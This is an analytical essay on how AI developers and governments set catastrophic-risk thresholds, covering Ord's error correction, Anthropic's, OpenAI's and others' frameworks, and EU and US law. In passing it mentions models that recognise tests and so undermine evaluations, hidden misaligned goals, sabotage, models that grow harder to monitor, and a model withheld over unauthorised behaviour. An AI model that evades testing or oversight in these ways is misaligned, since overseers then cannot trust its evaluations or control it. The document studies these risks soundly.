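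Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock them when their warnings don't come true (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). According to the publisher's summary of Jonas in *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to become a Cassandra in reverse, a prophet who turns out to be wrong because people believe him.

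This is fair to the people who gave the warnings, but it makes their record hard to check, since a successful warning and a false alarm can both end with nothing happening. It helps to ask whether anyone acted on the warning. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva, some critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists switched it on anyway, so the warning can't be why the Earth survived. But its survival only rules out a high risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived a one-in-a-million chance of disaster too.

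Counting successes and failures together is a better way to judge confidence. A safety officer who studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. This flight record is much better evidence against the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 than any list of disasters. People who forecast an AI catastrophe have no such record, which is one reason their estimates differ so widely.

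### Putting a number on possible error

Ord and colleagues turn the warning into a calculation. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they give the chance on the assumption that their analysis is sound. The overall chance also has to include the case in which it is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

- X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the analysis is sound.
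- P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is sound, which is the figure in the experts' report.
- P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed.

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

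A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: in the calculations, in the model (as at Castle Bravo) and in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

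The correction matters most for very small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the black hole risk, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The chance of a mistake in such an argument is far larger than that. If the reported risk is 10 per cent, a small chance of error hardly changes it.

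A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean danger, however. Physicists had put the risk of an earlier American collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions so far, but nobody would be alive to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit.

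In the invented example, the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its analysis is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if so:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199

Expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,990. Release would still save 2,000 lives, so the net gain falls from 1,000 lives to 10. If the chance of error were 2 per cent instead of 1, release would cause about 980 more deaths than it prevented.

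The forecast of lives saved may also be wrong, but the model could save more or fewer people than expected. When a risk estimate is very low, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower.

The correction is even more restrictive for a developer with a fixed risk limit of 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error alone contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Even if its analysis found no risk at all, the developer would have to make a serious error less likely or less dangerous before release.

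### How much humility is enough?

The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. In the example, lowering this chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent brings the net gain back up to 910 lives. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest term to estimate and concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. Critics and developers can therefore choose a value that supports the decision they want, high to stop a release or low to go ahead.

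The problem is worse when a warning against overconfidence comes without a number, because developers and critics can't tell from the warning alone when a risk estimate is high enough. If a developer doubles its estimate out of modesty, a critic can ask why it didn't triple it, and can ask again after every increase.

People who predict disaster can also be overconfident. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of extinction from superintelligence, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it is. The overall chance is then about 81 per cent. Allowing for such doubt makes near-certainty in either direction harder to defend, but it does not make the danger negligible.

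Plans to control a technology can also rest on overconfidence. Like developers who are too sure that they can keep a superintelligence under control, supporters of a worldwide ban may be too sure that governments would enforce it for decades without abusing it. Jonas considered whether a benevolent tyranny and a "noble lie" might be necessary to prevent an ecological disaster. Dinneen defends these passages as warnings meant to get people to change voluntarily before someone forces them to. Taken literally, the passages would require rulers to trust their own judgement enough to deceive everyone else, which would itself risk hubris.

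Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils because there is no plausible mechanism for disaster in either case. With AI, there may be plausible mechanisms both if we develop it and if we don't, and the two risks need not be equal.

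They also admit that their own argument could be wrong. If there were a 90 per cent chance that people should take reported risks at face value, the estimate in the one-in-a-billion case would be about one in 10 million instead of one in a million. That is still 100 times the reported figure. Doubting the correction therefore doesn't eliminate it, nor does it start an endless series of further increases, as the critic's demands for more modesty could.

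### Small steps and outside review

Defenders of the warning can reply that it is meant to change how people proceed, not to settle whether a particular model is too dangerous. In a 1955 essay quoted by Nielsen, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. He expected safety to come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". On this view, a developer should take small steps, let outsiders check its work and avoid actions it can't reverse. For example, a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't get the copies back once it has published the trained network for anyone to download.

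Feynman writes that engineers usually develop aircraft engines by testing first the materials, then the parts, and only then the whole engine, so that they find most faults while they are still cheap to fix. NASA instead put the shuttle's main engine together all at once, which made its faults harder to find and correct. For risk estimates, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. Outside review also helps when several developers face the same choice, since the most overconfident may otherwise go first (a form of the unilateralist's curse).

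Independent arguments also help. The analysis of possible LHC black holes that Mangano co-wrote gave three arguments for safety. The first was that the black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would get stuck in the Earth, which has survived. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger.

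Developers can estimate how much review is worthwhile. In the example with a 1 per cent chance of error, suppose that outside reviewers would catch 99 of every 100 serious flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they found a flaw, the developer would withhold the model. The expected net gain would then rise from 10 lives to about 980, before accounting for delay. Each month of waiting would reduce that gain by about 80 lives, because the model would have less time in use before a better one replaced it. A six-month review would be well worth it, while a full year of review would lose slightly more lives than it saved. This calculation shows when humility becomes excessive, but it does so by weighing lives against lives, as under a risk-benefit criterion.

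Small steps can also make people overconfident. NASA flew the shuttle one mission at a time, and each success made officials more willing to accept the eroded seals. Their standards for the main engine also slipped. American aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to accept that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. To guard against this, an AI developer could decide before testing which near misses would count as failures, and have outsiders check that it keeps to the list. Even then, small steps are useful only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

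## How AI developers decide

NASA's standards for the shuttle's engine slipped because the people who wanted to fly also decided what counted as a failure. AI companies try to guard against this by writing down in advance which AI abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. But each company sets its own rules and can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five versions of its rules between February and July 2026.

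### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's earlier rules resembled a fixed limit on risk, but they didn't give a number. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, uses a risk-benefit criterion, with the aim of making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

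The policy has four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out what a developer should be able to argue once a model crosses it.

| Threshold | What the AI system could do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
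| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19, or worse | Well-funded attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause one either |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Use its access to sensitive systems for sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The system won't carry out such sabotage |
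| Automated research | Do the work of a large, first-rate research team, or speed it up dramatically | Neither users, employees nor the AI itself will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" in each case and gives no maximum probability, because it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that this creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like outside bodies to judge the arguments, eventually under national regulation. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether its arguments are good enough.

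A strong argument of this kind is close to a safety case, so it seems to put the burden of proof on the developer. But the arguments in the table are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans, listed in a separate column, are often weaker. Against the risk of new biological weapons, it recommends security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to apply its existing protections to more uses and share policy ideas with governments. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is ultimately a matter of trust, since the company can change its contents at any time.

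Anthropic has changed its threshold for new weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force in April, the threshold covered a system that could "significantly help" a team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Since May, the damage only has to be comparable to Covid-19, but the system has to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. A model that helps a great deal without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic (2026) explains the change in half a sentence, as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". That may well be true, but outsiders have little else to help them judge whether the company improved the rule or relaxed it.

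### What the Risk Reports weigh

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify that risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees who help oversee the company) must also approve the report.

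The February 2026 report shows how Anthropic makes this judgement. In about four pages on the benefits of its "operating as a frontier AI company", Anthropic says it can prioritise especially beneficial uses of AI, make safety practices practical, and inform the world about AI. The risk-benefit determination follows in less than a page.

The developer in the invented example compares the lives a particular model would save with the expected deaths from the same model. Anthropic's list describes a much broader benefit, the good the company does by staying at the frontier. That good is hard to express in the same unit as a chance of catastrophe. It is also not tied to any particular model, so Anthropic could cite it in favour of almost any release that keeps the company competitive. A risk-benefit criterion is supposed to rule out some actions, but when benefits are described this way, it is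 hard to tell what Anthropic's would rule out.

Some of the evidence about risk was thin. In February, Anthropic judged that the risk from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That is a small sample, and the employees were judging their own company's model, though it is sensible to ask people who work with a model every day.

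Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its conclusions about misalignment as a chain of claims, with likelihoods expressed in words. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have unnoticed harmful goals that show up across many situations. Another is that if they did have such goals, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

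Readers can take these words to mean very different things. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 per cent, while another takes them to mean 10 per cent and 55 per cent:

- chance of hidden misalignment that safeguards would not contain, first reader: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3 per cent
- the same chance, second reader: 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5 per cent

The two readers agree with everything in the report, but their estimates differ by a factor of 15. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower than either estimate, because a misaligned model might never try to cause one. Both estimates would be far above a limit of 1 in 10,000, but nobody can hold Anthropic to a limit unless the report gives a number.

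The "very unlikely" grade combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, as with the three arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, but only if they don't share a flaw. Models that recognise when they are being tested could undermine both the behavioural tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and it had Claude review the assessment.

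Some of Anthropic's risk ratings got worse between February and August. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic sounded less sure of it. The company also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after discovering that its filters against weapons requests had not been running on some traffic for 11 months. Constantin (2026) gives the scale in the title *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February argument had relied on those filters, and Anthropic didn't know about the gap. To its credit, the company published the error, which is the kind that Ord and colleagues' correction allows for.

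Outside review of Anthropic's August Risk Report has been partial. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report but had not done so for this one, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of it and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

### A threshold crossed on a forecast

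Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods make training 9 times as effective in a normal year, they make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year at double speed.

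In August, Anthropic reported that research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No one can measure the speed of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

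On November 10, in a filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* stresses that the company has not shown that any system can improve itself on its own.

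Acting on a forecast is a useful precaution. Benchmark results show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them will set its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on some of the forecasts it had seen.

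Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search the records for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report in which redactions hide something important.

On November 30, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that its policy didn't require. The company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will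 also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called for governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is stricter than the company's policy, which leaves the decision to him and a colleague.

Anthropic's policy requires it to explain publicly why the benefits of the models it uses justify their risks, but it doesn't have to give a similar explanation when it holds back a model or delays a training run. If a six-week delay turned out to be too long, Anthropic would not have to disclose that in a Risk Report.

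### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. The company applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

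A model that OpenAI rates High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. The company's leaders decide what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

Developers can set risk thresholds with similar names at very different levels. For self-improvement, one way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed. The two companies use different baselines, but a developer that had only doubled its speed could have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's.

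### "Cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, though it had not shown that Astra met the definition. Ordinarily, a capability threshold applies once testers have shown that a model has the ability, so whoever wants restrictions must provide the evidence. If the threshold also applies when testers can't rule out the ability, that burden shifts to whoever wants to go ahead.

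It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One successful attack proves that a model can carry out an attack, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries on average has about a 21 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 attempts with no successes, and that result covers only the methods they tried. A criminal with better tools or more patience might do better.

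Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February 2026 but resolved it differently. It found that "confidently ruling out" an earlier version of its automated-research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It still decided that its model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution, without accepting that its rules required this.

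OpenAI's reversal of the burden of proof was limited, because the company itself judged whether it had met the burden, and the question concerned only what Astra could do. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra had the capabilities in question, the argument moved to safeguards. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and spent the rest of August tightening its controls. On September 1 it classed Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, less than a month after the first warning, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

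In practice, "Critical" meant that OpenAI had to satisfy itself about access and monitoring before release, not that release was too dangerous. This resembles Steel's preference for the effective precaution that sacrifices the least, since a restricted release keeps most of the benefits that a ban would give up. Whether the precaution was enough depends on how well the restrictions hold, which the capability level doesn't measure.

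OpenAI made the opposite decision about the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's main thresholds, High and Critical, don't cover such behaviour because they describe only what a model is able to do. OpenAI therefore stopped the more worrying release for a reason outside those thresholds, and it described the decision as a trade-off rather than the application of a limit.

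### Safety cases and perplexity

In September, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before training continues. Developers would then bear the burden of proof during training as well as before release. The Hugging Face attack showed that harm can occur as early as training. But a safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet has to rely on evidence from weaker models, which becomes less informative the further training goes beyond them. Training would have to stop at intervals, and someone would have to choose when.

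In November, OpenAI suggested choosing them by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then

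perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a threshold would be a value that developers may not go below until they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient.

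Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it throughout training and it changes gradually. By contrast, a model can jump from failing a set of hacking tasks to passing all of them, after which the tasks no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. To compare companies, inspectors would need to use the same text for every model, keep it secret so that nobody trains on it, and adjust for differences in how models split up words.

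But perplexity is an even weaker measure of danger than a test of dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills such as breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ in how dangerous they are. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and would have to rely mainly on those to identify particular dangers. It hasn't proposed a value for the threshold.

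At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. This condition is better chosen than the threshold that triggers it, because if people can't follow what a model is doing, most other evidence about its safety becomes less reliable too.

OpenAI also warns against overconfidence. It wants a cap on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if developers align it perfectly, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The cap could rise as safety techniques improve, and OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far. It also sets a fixed limit that no benefit can outweigh, writing that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In the same statement, it calls continuing to build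 smarter AI imperative.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For advanced AI research abilities, it also does so before using the model widely inside the company. The safety case must show that the risks have been reduced to "manageable levels". This is a fixed limit on risk, but like Anthropic's old "acceptable levels", it is not quantified.

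In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from specific catastrophes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" them. If so, and if Meta couldn't reduce the risk, it would stop development. If the model would only help significantly towards a catastrophe, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes this a limit on marginal risk, so a model as dangerous as one already available could pass.

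xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers. Under its framework of August 2025, it would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The model also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons.

These figures are test scores, though they look like risk thresholds. A score of 1 in 20 is a share of the questions on a test, not the likelihood of harm, and it doesn't account for how many people will ask, what they could do with the answers or how many would die. If malicious users sent 10,000 such requests, a model just inside the limit could answer nearly 500 of them. Those answers might be disastrous if the model could explain how to make a weapon, or harmless if it could provide no more than an encyclopedia does. A model that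 lied 49 per cent of the time would pass the honesty test, and its score wouldn't show whether the lies mattered.

A score can still be useful if a risk model connects it to harm, as in Campos and colleagues' scheme. Without such a model, a developer can't tell whether a limit of half, a third or a tenth is safe enough or needlessly strict.

| Developer | What triggers the rule | What follows | Nearest position |
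|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Safeguards, and a published judgement that benefits justify risks | Risk-benefit criterion |
| OpenAI | Abilities that it finds or, for Astra, could not rule out | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | Precautionary principle |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A safety case | Fixed limit without a number |
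| Meta | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | No release, or a halt to development | Fixed limit on marginal risk |
| xAI | Scores on tests | No deployment until the score is good enough | Fixed limit, but not on risk |

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the rules of 12 developers in much more detail. The assessors scored each developer on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

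They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The lowest ceiling is in analysing and evaluating risks, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on that, using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Governance has the highest ceiling, probably because companies can borrow practices from other industries. Even so, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

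Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and their plans to guard against loss of control consisted mainly of research they hoped to do. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several compared their risk with that of competitors.

The scores favour companies that state a limit on risk. A company that sincerely preferred to weigh risks against benefits would lose marks. Three of the assessors, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped devise the scheme behind the criteria. The assessors scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They finished before Anthropic's rewrite and the events of 2026. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn were more cautious than a low score would suggest.

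The finding about acceptable risk holds despite these objections, because it matters under a risk-benefit criterion too. When companies write that they "may consider" a pause without making clear who can order one, outsiders can't predict the decision or judge it afterwards. To decide whether OpenAI released Astra too early or should never have delayed it, people would need to know how much risk the company was willing to accept, and for what benefit.

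## How governments draw the line, and what the public accepts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary safety commitments, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

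Each company sets its own threshold, so one that defined "intolerable" loosely enough could keep the promise without ever holding anything back. The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Nine months later, at the next summit in Paris, experts were still debating whether AI could have precise limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. The usual objection is that AI has too short a record of accidents. According to the OECD's account, some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

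### The European Union: the provider defines "acceptable"

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how much may remain. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta chose not to in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their obligations.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. A company that signs must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify its method. For the main dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, it defines a series of risk tiers. These are in effect capability thresholds, because the company must define them by what a model can do and be able to measure whether a model has reached them. At least one must be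 a tier that the current model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose how much risk to accept, but they have to set their risk tiers in advance, so they can't adjust that level just before a release. They can revise the tiers later if they record what changed and why.

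The Code also requires the company to leave a safety margin, partly because a model may improve after testing, testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at 60 per cent on a hacking test and its new model scores 50 per cent. If past models later turned out to be up to 15 points better than their first scores, the company should treat the new model as if it had reached the tier. But the Code doesn't prescribe the size of the margin, and a company that assumed an error of only 5 points would conclude that the model was still below the tier.

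If the risk is still unacceptable with the margin included, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market.

The provider therefore chooses a fixed limit, which the regulator can question. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but a company can define its tiers by capability alone, without stating a probability or weighing benefits. The Code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but concludes only that companies should consider current trends when they look for dangers. It comes closest to warning against excessive caution when it encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". That helps a company choose between safeguards, but not decide whether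 withholding a model would do more harm than releasing it.

Companies have had these obligations since August 2, 2025. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From then on it can demand information, get access to a model, have it recalled, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers let officials challenge a weak justification, but without a common limit they have to argue each case on the company's own criteria.

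Regulators also need enough skilled staff. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned in 2025 that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They had assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, but expected hundreds of models to pass the compute threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

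### American states: a size of harm without a probability

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

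SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the severity of harm but not for its likelihood. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. But SB 53 would still allow a developer that estimated a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe to release the model if its own framework allowed this and it reported the risk honestly.

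The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It didn't specify how likely the harm had to be for a risk to be unreasonable. In American negligence law, courts often decide this by weighing the danger against the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of preventing the harm. If judges had read the Act the same way, they would have applied something like a risk-benefit criterion to frontier models.

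That won't happen, because the governor signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Number for severity | Number for likelihood | Benefits weighed | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Not required | Developer, under the Commission's supervision |
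| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | No | Not required | Developer |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people or $1 billion | No | Possibly, by a court | State, through the word "unreasonable" |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | No | Not required | Developer |

These laws require companies to explain their decisions, and a company can be punished for breaking a rule it has published. But companies have little reason to publish a strict rule, because a strict rule is easier to break.

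### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 an order from the American federal government led Anthropic to shut down a model that was already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and had given a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days after the public release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

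The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use (the wording given in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*). As in the state laws, there was no numerical threshold for how likely the harm had to be.

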